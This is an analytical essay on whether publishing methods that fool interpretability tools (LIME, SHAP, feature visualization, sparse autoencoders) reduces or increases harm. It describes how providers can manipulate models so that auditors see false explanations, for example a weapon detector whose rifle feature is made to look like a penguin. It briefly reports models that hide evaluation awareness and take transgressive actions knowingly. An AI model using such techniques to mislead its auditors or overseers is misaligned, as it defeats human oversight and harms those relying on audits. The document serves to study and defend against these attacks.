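# Publishing methods that fool interpretability tools: does it reduce or increase harm, and may reliability depend on good intent?

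## What interpretability tools do and what it means to fool one

An interpretability tool produces a human-readable account, called an explanation, of what an AI model or part of it responds to or bases its output on. An explanation may be an image, a ranking of input features or a list of features active inside the model. People want explanations because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, people specify how neural networks learn but not what they learn. Most explanations are therefore post-hoc, which means they are computed for a finished model that was not built to be understandable. Some researchers publish fooling methods, which are deliberate changes to a model or its input that make an interpretability tool misreport the model's behavior.

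Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, and a regulator suspects that it turns people down because of their race. Nobody can tell from the model's parameters why it rejects an applicant, so the regulator runs LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools that rank the inputs by their influence on each decision. Race ranks near the bottom, and the bank passes. In 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that such a result can be worthless. They built a classifier that discriminated in use, yet LIME and SHAP consistently produced innocent-looking explanations for it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) counts this finding among the most significant in its field.

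One question is whether the paper did more good than harm. Examiners who read it learn not to trust a clean ranking from a bank with something to hide, but such a bank can also learn from it how to produce one. A second question, which would remain even if nobody had published anything, is whether it is acceptable to check a bank with a method that works only when the bank is honest.

The bank in this story is the provider, the party that builds or runs the model and often supplies the explanation. The examiner is an auditor, a party that examines a model it did not build. The bank would be fairwashing, the usual term for using misleading explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

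### Four kinds of tool

LIME and SHAP are feature attribution tools, which score each feature of a model's input (such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income) by how much it contributed to the output. LIME takes one input, generates many altered copies of it, records the model's output on each copy and fits a simple formula to the results. LIME's explanation consists of the weights that this formula gives the features.

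SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who produced it together. Suppose a loan model gives an average score of 50 when it has neither the applicant's income nor the postcode, 60 with the income alone, 40 with the postcode alone, and 45 with both. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 7.5. The postcode takes away 10 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its share is −12.5. The two shares add up to −5, the change from the average score of 50 to the final score of 45.

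However, most models cannot run with a feature missing. SHAP in its common form fills the gap with values from other people and averages the outputs, so the model scores many applicants who do not exist. LIME's altered copies are also invented. Both tools depend on the assumption that the model treats invented applicants as it treats real ones, which failed in the experiment by Slack and colleagues.

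For images, the usual form of attribution is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the pixels. The simplest version computes how much the score for a label such as "dog" would change if a given pixel changed slightly (formally, the gradient of the output with respect to the input). Such a map can highlight the right region of a photograph without showing what the model does with that region. Barez and colleagues see this limit in attribution generally.

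A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, it might tell a refused applicant that they would have got the loan with 4,000 euros more in yearly income. This gives the applicant something to act on, which a ranking does not. Counterfactual explanations are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has minimally altered to make a model err. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, a survey of more than 50 papers, distinguish the two by purpose, since counterfactual explanations are used to interpret a model and adversarial examples to deceive it.

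Feature visualization examines a single unit inside the network, such as one artificial neuron. A program starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the unit respond more strongly. Researchers treat the final image as a picture of what the unit detects, so whiskers and pointed ears would suggest that the unit has something to do with cats. They are using one extreme, synthetic image to infer how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues have published fooling methods that make this inference fail.

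Sparse autoencoders are the newest of the four and serve mostly for language models. Researchers turned to them because a single unit often seems to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or millions:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here a is the list of numbers describing the activity at one point in the model, each d is a fixed direction for one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature. At any moment, nearly all the strengths are zero. A person or another language model looks at the texts that switch a feature on and writes a label for it, such as "explosives" or "words of praise". The explanation is the list of labeled features that were active while the model produced an answer.

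Anyone who reads that list is studying the second network instead of the first. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, that using a second network is mostly unnecessary because the original units are far more readable than the field had believed. Some practical support comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), who found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do and help an auditor find hidden behaviors in modified models. However, the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

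### Who relies on explanations

Baniecki and Biecek list regulatory audits, model debugging and scientific discovery among the uses of explanations, and they say a manipulated explanation would be a real threat in systems that help judges decide on bail. The European Union's AI Act, Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act increasingly require outside assessments of high-risk systems, according to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026). The same paper lists problems that outside researchers have faced. During a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook, the algorithm changed without notice. In other cases, companies repeatedly delayed promised data, withheld it, or handed over data with errors that undermined the published research.

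Some auditors have no access to the model they audit. The news organization The Markup, for example, has audited Amazon's product recommendation system, which outsiders cannot query. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes a workaround in which the auditor trains a separate model to reproduce the recommendations people have observed, then runs LIME or SHAP on that model.

Developers of large language models now use interpretability tools when deciding whether a model is fit for release. Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features and other interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes another tool from that audit, which turns a model's internal activity into sentences. Researchers used it to find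 cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and they corroborated these findings with independent methods. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 is aware, while taking some reckless or destructive actions, that they are transgressive. It based this finding on interpretability analyses, as transcripts of the model's answers could not settle the question alone.

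The work has since moved closer to daily operations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to catch misaligned behavior as it happens in training and deployment, and to investigate incidents such as cyber exploits against real people and systems. In all these cases, Anthropic both provides and examines the model. It has strong reasons to want accurate explanations for its own use, but a regulator or customer who reads the published result has to trust the company's account of how it reached that result.

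More decisions may come to depend on such results. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, presents interpretability as a way to win enough trust for AI to be used in high-stakes settings. If explanations become a requirement for use in those settings, a false one becomes more valuable to a provider whose model would otherwise be excluded.

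### How an explanation comes to be false

When an explanation is misleading, often nobody is to blame. Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations for the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters, which is a serious defect in a method meant to explain the model. *Rule of Thumb* notes that auditors who work with a mimic face two layers of error, because the mimic only approximates the real system and the explanation only approximates the mimic.

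Sparse autoencoders have had similar trouble. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post from 2026, describes a feature that researchers had labeled "God" but that responded to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to the label. Different teams also produced different maps of the same model. Barez and colleagues warn that a safety team might inspect the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malice, find nothing and declare the model safer, while features with harmless-sounding labels contribute to deceptive behavior.

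Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), distinguish such shortcomings from attacks on explanations. The distinction matters for publication because an unintended error may make a fair bank look bad as easily as an unfair one look good, whereas a deceiver chooses the direction of the error, and chooses it again each time the tool is repaired.

Deliberate falsification can start with the input. In the notation of Baniecki and Biecek, f is the model, x an input and g(f, x) the explanation of the model's output on x. Someone replaces x with a slightly different x′ such that

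f(x′) ≈ f(x), but g(f, x′) ≠ g(f, x).

The survey's example is a photograph of a dog with changes too faint for a human to see. The model still classifies it as a dog, but the explanation looks completely different. The deceiver needs to control the model's input but not the model itself, so they may be a customer or an outsider. The manipulation usually affects only the inputs the deceiver has altered, although Noppel and Wressnegger also describe universal manipulations, where one alteration works on many inputs.

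Someone who controls the model can do more. They can replace f with a model f′ whose explanations differ but whose outputs are nearly the same, f′(x) ≈ f(x), for every input in the data. The outputs must stay close because the manipulated model still has to pass ordinary tests. Noppel and Wressnegger define this condition exactly in two ways. A manipulated model is ε-accurate if its accuracy on test data is at most ε below the original's, and ε-agreeing if its answers differ from the original's on at most a fraction ε of inputs. If ε is small, an examiner who checks only performance will see almost no difference.

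The surveys classify the remaining attacks differently. Baniecki and Biecek group together attacks that change both the data and the model, such as backdoors, where a hidden pattern in the input triggers behavior that someone planted in the model during training. Noppel and Wressnegger add manipulation of the whole system, in which the deceiver controls every part of the pipeline, including the part that computes the explanation. They place fairwashing in this class and consider it secondary whether anyone introduced the bias on purpose. A bank that discovers an accidental bias in its loan model and hides it therefore belongs in the same class as one that planned to discriminate. These differences are in the threat model, a statement of what a deceiver wants, knows and can change. A provider can change the model and often the explanation software too, so the loan audit calls for a demanding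 threat model.

It can be hard to tell error from manipulation. Some developers train a model so that its explanations match ones people consider correct, aiming to make it attend to the object in a picture and ignore the background. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that this resembles manipulating a model, and ask whether the model really learns to avoid the wrong cues or whether the developers have accidentally forged its explanations. If they have, they did so without intending to deceive anyone, and they may be the first to be misled.

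### Three meanings of "dual-use"

People call interpretability research dual-use for several largely unrelated reasons. The oldest is that people who understand a network better can build a more capable one. The developers of H3 and Hyena, two language-model designs for handling longer texts, drew on earlier interpretability work by Anthropic, though such cases have been few and neither design displaced the standard one. Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supported the research and guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He nevertheless urged researchers to keep their work closed once it got there, and to share it only among people committed not to push the frontier. A commenter replied that tools become good through thousands of small improvements by the people who use them, so secrecy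 would do more harm than Soares supposed. The capabilities argument has become less hypothetical since Goodfire, an interpretability company, described in 2026 how it wants to use such tools to control what a model learns during training, which makes them tools for building models as well as inspecting them.

Others worry that interpretability research could help people attack models. A published account of how a model refuses dangerous requests may help someone get around the refusal, and the techniques that correct a false belief in a model can also insert one. Barez and colleagues, who give these examples, ask for responsible disclosure but reject the conclusion that interpretability research should be restricted.

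The dispute over fooling methods is about the deception of people who use the tools. A fooling method need not make the model more capable or get past any of its safeguards. The bank's model keeps doing what the bank wants, and the harm occurs because an examiner believes the explanation and signs the report. Soares could propose sharing findings only among people who had promised not to misuse them. That is harder to arrange here, because every examiner, journalist and court that might rely on a LIME or SHAP ranking needs to hear about weaknesses in those tools.

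## A test case: feature visualizations that can be made to show anything

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, describes methods for fooling feature visualization, a tool that synthesizes an image to activate a single unit. The paper is a useful test case because it combines working deceptions with measurements on unmanipulated networks, a mathematical proof and an explicit argument for making all of this public.

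Researchers developed feature visualization partly because photographs can mislead. If the photographs that most strongly activate a unit all show cows in a field, the unit may be responding to the cows or to the grass. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argued that synthesizing an image separates the causes of a unit's activity from things that merely accompany them, and so reveals what the unit responds to. They did not expect the method to give a full understanding by itself. Others proposed it as a tool for auditing AI systems, and Geirhos and colleagues cite those proposals as a reason to study how a dishonest provider could manipulate it. Researchers still use the method. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, and *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts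 brain activity.

### Putting the Mona Lisa in a network

A synthesized image shows a unit's ordinary behavior only if the network processes that image as it processes photographs. But the two kinds of image differ enough that a small classifier trained by Geirhos and colleagues told them apart with 99.49% accuracy on new images. A network can therefore respond one way to photographs and another way to synthesized images.

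They demonstrated this on Inception-V1, an older network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a method they call a fooling circuit, they made the visualizations of some units resemble the Mona Lisa, Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* and a photograph of puppies. In another experiment they permuted the visualizations of the whole last layer, so that each unit had the picture belonging to a unit 100 places away. The permutation would be more useful to a deceiver, because an auditor would be suspicious of a Renaissance portrait inside an image classifier but would have no reason to question a plausible picture attached to the wrong unit.

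The manipulated network was almost as accurate as the original. Its top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which its top prediction is correct, fell from 69.146% to 68.744%. Its top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct class is among its top five predictions, fell from 88.858% to 88.330%. By Noppel and Wressnegger's definition, the manipulated network is ε-accurate with ε at about 0.004. Geirhos and colleagues also tested it on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs from the same classes, where its prediction matched the original's on 9,952 of 10,000. On NINCO, a set of photographs that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, the two networks' predictions matched 98.62% of the time.

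A second fooling method left accuracy unchanged. It exploits the fact that synthesized images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, for example, the optimized image activates the model's face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face. Geirhos and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50, another image classifier, and gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same visualization, although the units still responded differently to photographs. The manipulated network classified every image in ImageNet-V2 and NINCO the same way as the original, so an auditor comparing the two networks' outputs on those images would have found no difference.

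The methods also worked on a ResNet-50 that its developers had trained to withstand adversarial examples. The same small classifier still separated photographs from synthesized images 99.19% of the time. Making the visualizations of a whole layer nearly identical did lower the network's accuracy this time, but only from 63.924% to 63.784%.

All of this assumes that the deceiver controls the network, which is a demanding requirement. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people cannot rely on feature visualizations of a network they did not train themselves, and almost no auditor has trained the network they are auditing. They also list weaknesses in their own methods. The fooling circuit falsifies the visualization of the target unit, but not those of other units involved in the deception. And once people know that a particular fooling method might be used, they can easily develop a way to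 detect it. Geirhos and colleagues expect deceivers to respond by revising their methods, as has happened with adversarial examples.

### Networks that nobody manipulated

The fooling circuit processes photographs and synthesized images along different paths. To find out whether ordinary networks do something similar without being built to, Geirhos and colleagues tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They chose units in the last layer because each is designed to respond to a known class, such as crocodiles or airplanes.

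If a visualization of the crocodile unit is a good guide to how the network recognizes crocodiles, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of crocodiles do. For each layer, the team ranked the units by how strongly they responded to an image and measured how well the rankings for two images agreed (the Spearman correlation). They then put the result on a scale:

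score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class, s_same the similarity between photographs of the same class, and s_diff the similarity between photographs of different classes. A visualization that scores 1 is as similar to crocodile photographs as they are to one another, and one that scores 0 is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are.

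The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, crocodile photographs were no more similar to the crocodile visualization than to photographs of flowers, dogs or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

An anonymous reviewer asked whether any unusual image would fail this check. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis with ImageNet-V2 and NINCO, whose photographs differ from those the network was built for. Same-class photographs in these sets were still far more similar to one another than visualizations were to photographs, except in the last few layers. Either unfamiliarity is not the cause, or synthesized images are far less familiar to the network than even NINCO's photographs.

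The check is fairly small. Comparing all classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the team sampled ten classes, with ten visualizations each, from a single network. The check also measures how an image passes through the network, which provides little direct evidence about whether a viewer will draw a false conclusion. A picture can take an unusual route to the crocodile unit and still look like a crocodile. But the condition that the fooling circuit exploits was already present in a network that nobody had manipulated, so a visualization can misrepresent how a network handles photographs even when nobody is trying to deceive. A visualization could also pass the check and still mislead. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, the visualization for a grass-detecting unit might be a realistic picture of a cow on grass, which would pass but could lead a reader to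 mistake the unit for a cow detector.

Geirhos and colleagues also found a simpler problem in ordinary networks. In three standard ResNets, between 2.28% and 4.36% of the units never activated for any of the roughly 1.3 million photographs in the ImageNet training set. (Inception-V1 had only 11 such units.) The team visualized channels, which are groups of units that apply the same filter across an image. The pictures of inactive channels were as rich as those of active ones, and nothing in the pictures distinguished the two groups. An auditor could therefore study a detailed picture of something the network never uses on ordinary photographs.

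Even when a unit does activate, the picture doesn't show where its output goes. The team points to a 1988 neuroscience study in which Lehky and Sejnowski examined units that looked like edge detectors. Only the units' outgoing connections showed that they helped determine whether a shaded surface was convex or concave.

### Why knowing the maximum reveals so little

Better software might produce better pictures, but Geirhos and colleagues proved that even a perfect tool would not be enough. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image and returns an activation between 0 and 1. A real image consists of many thousands of numbers, but the argument already works with one, so let the input x be a single number between 0 and 1. A perfect tool would find the inputs with the lowest and the highest activation and report both activations:

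Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

To understand the unit, someone must use these four values to predict f(x) for other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues call any rule for doing this a decoder, which could be a formula or an expert's judgment.

Proposition 1 concerns a very lazy decoder, which always predicts the midpoint between the lowest and the highest activation. Since f never leaves that range, the prediction is never wrong by more than half of it:

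|f(x) − (f_min + f_max)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2, for every x

Theorem 1 shows that no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder and every function f, there is another function f′ with the same four values for which the decoder's largest error is at least (f′_max − f′_min)/2. This holds even for someone who knows the unit belongs to a neural network.

Let f(x) = x, and let g(x) = x/100 until x = 0.99, after which g rises steeply to 1 at x = 1. Both functions have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a tool that finds these extremes perfectly gives the same output for both. Yet at x = 0.9, f is 0.9 and g is 0.009. Someone who predicts 0.9 is exactly right about f and off by about 0.9 on g. The prediction with the smallest worst-case error is halfway between the two values, at about 0.45, and is off by about 0.45 for either function.

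An even less favorable pair shows why nobody can guarantee a smaller error than by guessing the midpoint. Let h be a function that rises to 0.99 by x = 0.01 and then slowly to 1. It has the same minimum and maximum points as g, but at x = 0.5, g is 0.005 and h is 0.995. These values are 0.99 apart, so any single prediction is off by at least 0.495 for one of the two functions. Making the bends sharper brings this error as close to 0.5 as one likes. Someone who had never seen the visualization and always answered 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5.

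Theorem 2 extends the result to an easier task, where the person only has to say whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. In the example, the right answer at x = 0.5 is "minimum" for g and "maximum" for h, and the person cannot tell from the visualization which function it came from.

Extra knowledge about the function can help, but it has to be very strong:

| What the person knows about the function | Can they reliably predict f(x)? | Can they reliably tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
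|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It never changes faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is a straight-line (affine) function of several inputs | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes | Yes |
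| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The functions g and h both consist of straight pieces and only ever rise, so knowing either fact would not help to tell them apart. Knowing a tight limit on the slope would help. If a function rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 and its slope never exceeds 1, it must be f(x) = x. But if the slope can be as high as 2, the worst-case error is again 0.5.

The row on straight-line functions of several inputs may be surprising, since these functions are so simple. If inputs a and b each range from 0 to 1, the functions 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b both have their minimum where both inputs are 0 and their maximum where both are 1. But when a is 1 and b is 0, the first function returns 0.9 and the second returns 0.1. If a were an applicant's race and b their income, a lender that scored applicants mostly on race would have the same visualizations as one that scored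 them mostly on income.

These are worst-case results, so how much they matter depends on how real units behave. The row on neural networks includes trained ones, but the proof allows any training data, so it doesn't settle whether training on ordinary photographs mostly produces well-behaved units. Some evidence suggests that visualizations do carry information. In a 2021 experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed people visualizations of a unit and asked which of two photographs activated it strongly. People did better than chance, but they did better still when shown strongly activating photographs instead of visualizations. The photographs they chose between were also extreme cases, which made the task easier than predicting the unit's response to a random photograph.

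Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction. A person's way of reading visualizations may work for a particular unit, but for each such unit there is a possible unit with the same visualization for which it fails, and nobody yet knows how to tell the two apart in advance. They also note that their counterexamples are very simple functions, not contrived ones that training would never produce. They found "very preliminary" support for the idea that simpler units are easier to read. Across 84 units of Inception-V1, people tended to understand a unit better when the first steps of its visualization process followed a straighter path (a correlation of −0.36 between the path's curvature and people's scores). Over the whole path, the relationship was weak and not statistically significant.

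### Two failures under one name

The experiments and the theorems concern different failures, and the paper's definition of unreliability blurs them. In words, Geirhos and colleagues call visualizations unreliable if someone can change the picture while the unit's behavior stays the same. Their formula describes the reverse case, in which two units have the same picture but behave differently:

- Same behavior, different picture: f′(x) ≈ f(x) on natural images, but Φ(f′) ≠ Φ(f)
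- Same picture, different behavior: Φ(f′) = Φ(f), but f′(x) is far from f(x) for some x

A tool's output can be stable but useless, or unstable but reliable. A tool that returned a gray square for every unit would be useless, though nobody could change its output by manipulating the network. A tool that described every unit correctly but printed each description in a random color would keep giving different outputs for the same unit, yet people could still rely on the descriptions. The first tool would therefore pass a test of whether explanations stay stable when a model barely changes, while the second would fail.

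For an auditor, the more dangerous fault is the same picture with different behavior, because a harmful unit and a harmless one can then look alike. The theorems are about this fault, but the fooling experiments also produce the other one, in which the picture changes and the behavior doesn't. Geirhos and colleagues gave 512 units nearly the same visualization without changing how the network handled photographs, which left the auditor with 512 units that looked the same and behaved differently.

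When a unit's picture changes but its behavior does not, "behavior" has to mean behavior on natural images. If two functions agreed on every possible input, they would have the same maximum, and a perfect tool would return the same picture for both. The deceiver has to change the network's response to inputs that nobody would normally give it. An obvious countermeasure is therefore to look at the photographs that activate a unit most instead of synthesizing an image.

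### Later attacks on the same tool

Before Geirhos and colleagues attacked feature visualization, the workshop paper *Adversarial Attacks on Feature Visualization Methods* (Marty and colleagues, 2022) described how to modify a network so that its visualizations change. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) then showed that a deceiver can also manipulate which photographs from a dataset activate a unit most.

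The most direct response to *Don't trust your eyes* was a better attack, which Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) presented in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*. They objected that Geirhos and colleagues had added parts to the network, which an auditor could easily find by inspecting its architecture. Their own method changes only the values of existing parameters. In one test on ResNet-50, they made the visualization of the "wolf spider" unit resemble a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%, and the unit still identified wolf spiders just as well.

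Manipulation reduced accuracy less in larger networks. Bareeva and colleagues manipulated 16 versions of a smaller image classifier, and the version with the fewest parameters lost about 51 percentage points of accuracy, which any performance test would reveal. The four widest versions lost between 2 and 5 points, and their false pictures were among the most convincing.

They also worked through an audit of a weapon detector, which they built on CLIP, a widely used image model, and trained with false labels to classify every assault rifle as harmless. An auditor might discover this by breaking the model's activity into features, visualizing each one and tracing which features lead to the answer "no weapon". In the original model, the responsible feature's visualization clearly resembled a rifle. After the manipulation, it showed a gentoo penguin. The feature still identified rifles perfectly,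 and the detector still recognized 98.04% of other weapons, compared with 99.30% before. An auditor who relied on the picture would conclude that penguins make the model answer "no weapon", which would seem odd but not very alarming.

Looking at real photographs worked as a countermeasure in this case. Of the 100 test images that activated the rifle feature most after the manipulation, none showed a penguin, and most had also been in the top 100 before it. The result was less clear for the wolf spider unit, where fewer of the original top 100 remained and the most activating image was now a Dalmatian, although no other Dalmatians appeared in the top 100. Bareeva and colleagues add that the check needs labeled test data and may work less well on inputs unlike those the model was built for.

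A deceiver can also manipulate the photographs. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, changed both the synthesized images and the most activating photographs at the same time, with a loss of accuracy below 1%. This may not count as a false explanation, because if different photographs now activate a unit most, the unit's behavior has changed and the new photographs correctly show that. Bareeva and colleagues raise this concern, arguing that the method may alter the network's mechanisms instead of just the explanations. However, the 2024 preprint of *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* reports that in one layer of AlexNet, another image classifier, the full ranking of photographs by activation changed relatively little. If so, the few top photographs had become a poor sample of what the units respond to, and an auditor who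 looked only at those would still be misled.

Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky then studied circuits, which are small groups of connected units that together perform a task, such as detecting curves. Circuits partly withstood the attack on visualizations, so they developed a separate attack on circuits. After this attack, the scores for how much each part of the circuit contributes had a correlation of about 0.6 with the original scores, down from almost 1, while the unit at the end of the circuit kept its function.

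*VITAL* (2025) tries to make feature visualizations easier to understand by guiding the synthesis with statistics of real images. If synthesized images become more like photographs, it may be harder for a network to treat the two differently, which the fooling circuit relies on. But the theorems would still apply. Geirhos and colleagues note that their proofs extend to many variations on the method, including the use of the most activating photographs, because knowing a few high points of a function does not determine the rest of it.

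### The argument for publishing

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that someone could use their methods to deceive an auditor or regulator, but they believe the risk is lower if the knowledge is public. They argue that if people continued to take visualizations at face value, anyone who designed a fooling circuit would meet "an unsuspecting audience". They released the code for their experiments with the paper. They think the attack scenario is rarely plausible and note that most developers have good intentions, but they hold that a tool's reliability should not depend on assuming good intentions.

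This argument compares auditors and deceivers both knowing about the weakness with only deceivers knowing. It therefore assumes that a deceiver could have found such a method without the paper. If none could, auditors would not have been deceived this way had the paper been kept secret, even though they would not have suspected the weakness. The argument also assumes that auditors will hear the warning and act on it. Geirhos and colleagues offer no evidence for either assumption, because they experimented on networks, not on the people who audit them.

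If attacks are as rarely plausible as they think, publishing the fooling methods does little harm, but warning about deceivers also does little good. Most of the benefit would then come from the results about honest networks. A paper containing only those results and the theorems would have helped deceivers much less, and could still have given auditors reason not to treat a visualization as proof. The fooling methods add a demonstration of how bad the failure can get. A skeptical reader can dismiss a worst-case theorem as irrelevant to real networks more easily than a working image classifier whose feature visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

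The ICML slides for *Don't trust your eyes* recommend using feature visualization to explore a network and generate hypotheses, but not to confirm them. An auditor who follows this advice can still treat a suspicious picture as a reason to run further tests, but would not skip those tests because a picture looks innocent.

Bareeva and colleagues defend their own publication in similar terms, but they also give readers a specific check for detecting the attack. They accept that malicious actors could misuse the attack, but argue that exposing the risk and providing a way to detect it makes AI systems safer overall. To run the check, an auditor needs suitable photographs and access to the model's internal activations, and a provider with something to hide may not grant that access.

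## How to weigh what publication gives to each side

The argument that Geirhos and colleagues make for publishing is common in computer security, where programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity. Soldiers tend to believe the opposite, and a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire published a model meant to explain how both groups can be right about their own work. As Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes it, the model has two variables, which are how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Together they give four cases:

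| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **It helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open-source software |
| **It helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing, as between the FBI and the CIA |

A published fooling method can teach both dishonest providers and auditors something, so it probably counts as information sharing. Neither slogan settles that case, which requires estimating how much publication helps each group.

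### Why hiding works badly against repeated attacks

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of Swire's explanation for the disagreement, uses the example of a pit hidden under leaves. The pit may well stop the first intruder, but an intruder who gets past it will step around it next time and can tell friends where it is. How much hiding helps therefore depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt, and pass on what they learn.

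People who attack computers can usually do all of these. At the time, the US military reported over 10,000 attacks a month on its systems, and a hacker lost almost nothing when an attempt failed. A hacker studying a popular program could ruin several copies and buy another. But secrecy about surveillance keeps its value, because intruders can walk past a hidden camera many times without discovering it. A defender can also fill in the old pits and dig new ones between attacks, so that each attack is like a first attack.

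The security researcher Dave Aitel thought the comparison with physical defenses was worthless. In *Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) objected that Swire used "attack" for two different activities, breaking into someone else's computer and studying a program for weaknesses. People who study a program have it on their own machine, control it completely, and can restart it as often as they like.

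Anyone can download LIME and SHAP, so a bank preparing for an audit could run them in private on many versions of its loan model, learn from the results, and show the examiner only the version with the most innocent explanations. Keeping the workings of these tools secret would therefore be hard and would not protect the examiner for long. Choosing some of the tests at random after receiving the model would probably work better, because the bank could not tailor its model to those particular tests in advance.

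However, unlimited attempts are most useful to someone who already suspects that the tool has a weakness and knows roughly where to look. Swire reported that people who write software had repeatedly told him that finding a new flaw takes a lot of work and expertise. Aitel replied that the pay indicates how hard it is, since most people who do this for a living earn somewhere between what a gas-station attendant and a first-year lawyer make.

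Nobody can directly observe how much attackers learn from publication, because attackers do not announce what they already know. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, argued that this is harder to estimate than Swire had allowed, and warned that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions. Swire had compared the open-source view to the theory that stock prices already reflect all existing information, because open-source supporters seemed to assume that outsiders already knew about every flaw. Shostack thought they needed to assume only that attackers already know enough for publication not to help them further. Even that depends on how well information spreads among attackers, which is also hard to observe. In a reply, Swire conceded that there is less reason for secrecy if partial information is enough for a hacker.

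Swire's conclusion is easier to apply to the defenders' side. Disclosure does more good when a system has many independent users and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or order every user to adopt a defense. Nobody can warn everyone who relies on SHAP rankings without the banks hearing too, whereas an army can brief its own units.

### When both sides are searching

Counterterrorism raises a similar problem. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, the political scientists Shapiro and Siegel (2010) ask when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They distinguish general information, which people can analyze to discover unknown weaknesses, from target-specific information, which reveals a weakness the government already knows about. An exact account of how SHAP fills in missing features would be general information, and a working fooling method would be target-specific.

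In their model of general information, the government and the terrorists search for weaknesses at the same time, and anything the government releases speeds up both searches. Terrorists who keep searching may find a better target, but they have to pay for operatives in the field while the government repairs the weaknesses it finds. Eventually they stop and attack the best target found so far. Whether release helps depends mainly on which side searches more efficiently. If the government finds and repairs weaknesses much faster, searching may not be worthwhile for the terrorists, but if the terrorists are much faster, any release does harm.

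Shapiro and Siegel consider the second situation highly unlikely, because a society has far more analysts than a terrorist group does. That advantage is less certain in an audit. Academic researchers may well outnumber the people looking for ways to deceive an examiner, but a large bank or AI company can employ more engineers than its regulator, and those engineers know the model.

For target-specific information, the trade-off fits in one line. Let q be the chance that attackers know about the weakness and s the chance that an attack succeeds if they do. In simplified form, releasing the information reduces the expected harm if

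q_after × s_after < q_before × s_before

Release usually raises q and lowers s. If attackers almost certainly know already, q has little room to rise, and even a modest improvement in defense makes release worthwhile. Shapiro and Siegel suggest asking whether an outsider could easily notice the weakness. Anyone could see that trains carried dangerous chemicals close to the US Capitol, so discussing it told terrorists little. But if airport swabs routinely missed one class of explosives, an outsider would need substantial research to find out. In that case, they think the government should keep quiet about its detector standards. Methods that fool interpretability tools seem closer to the swab example, at least at first, since it took researchers to show that the tools failed.

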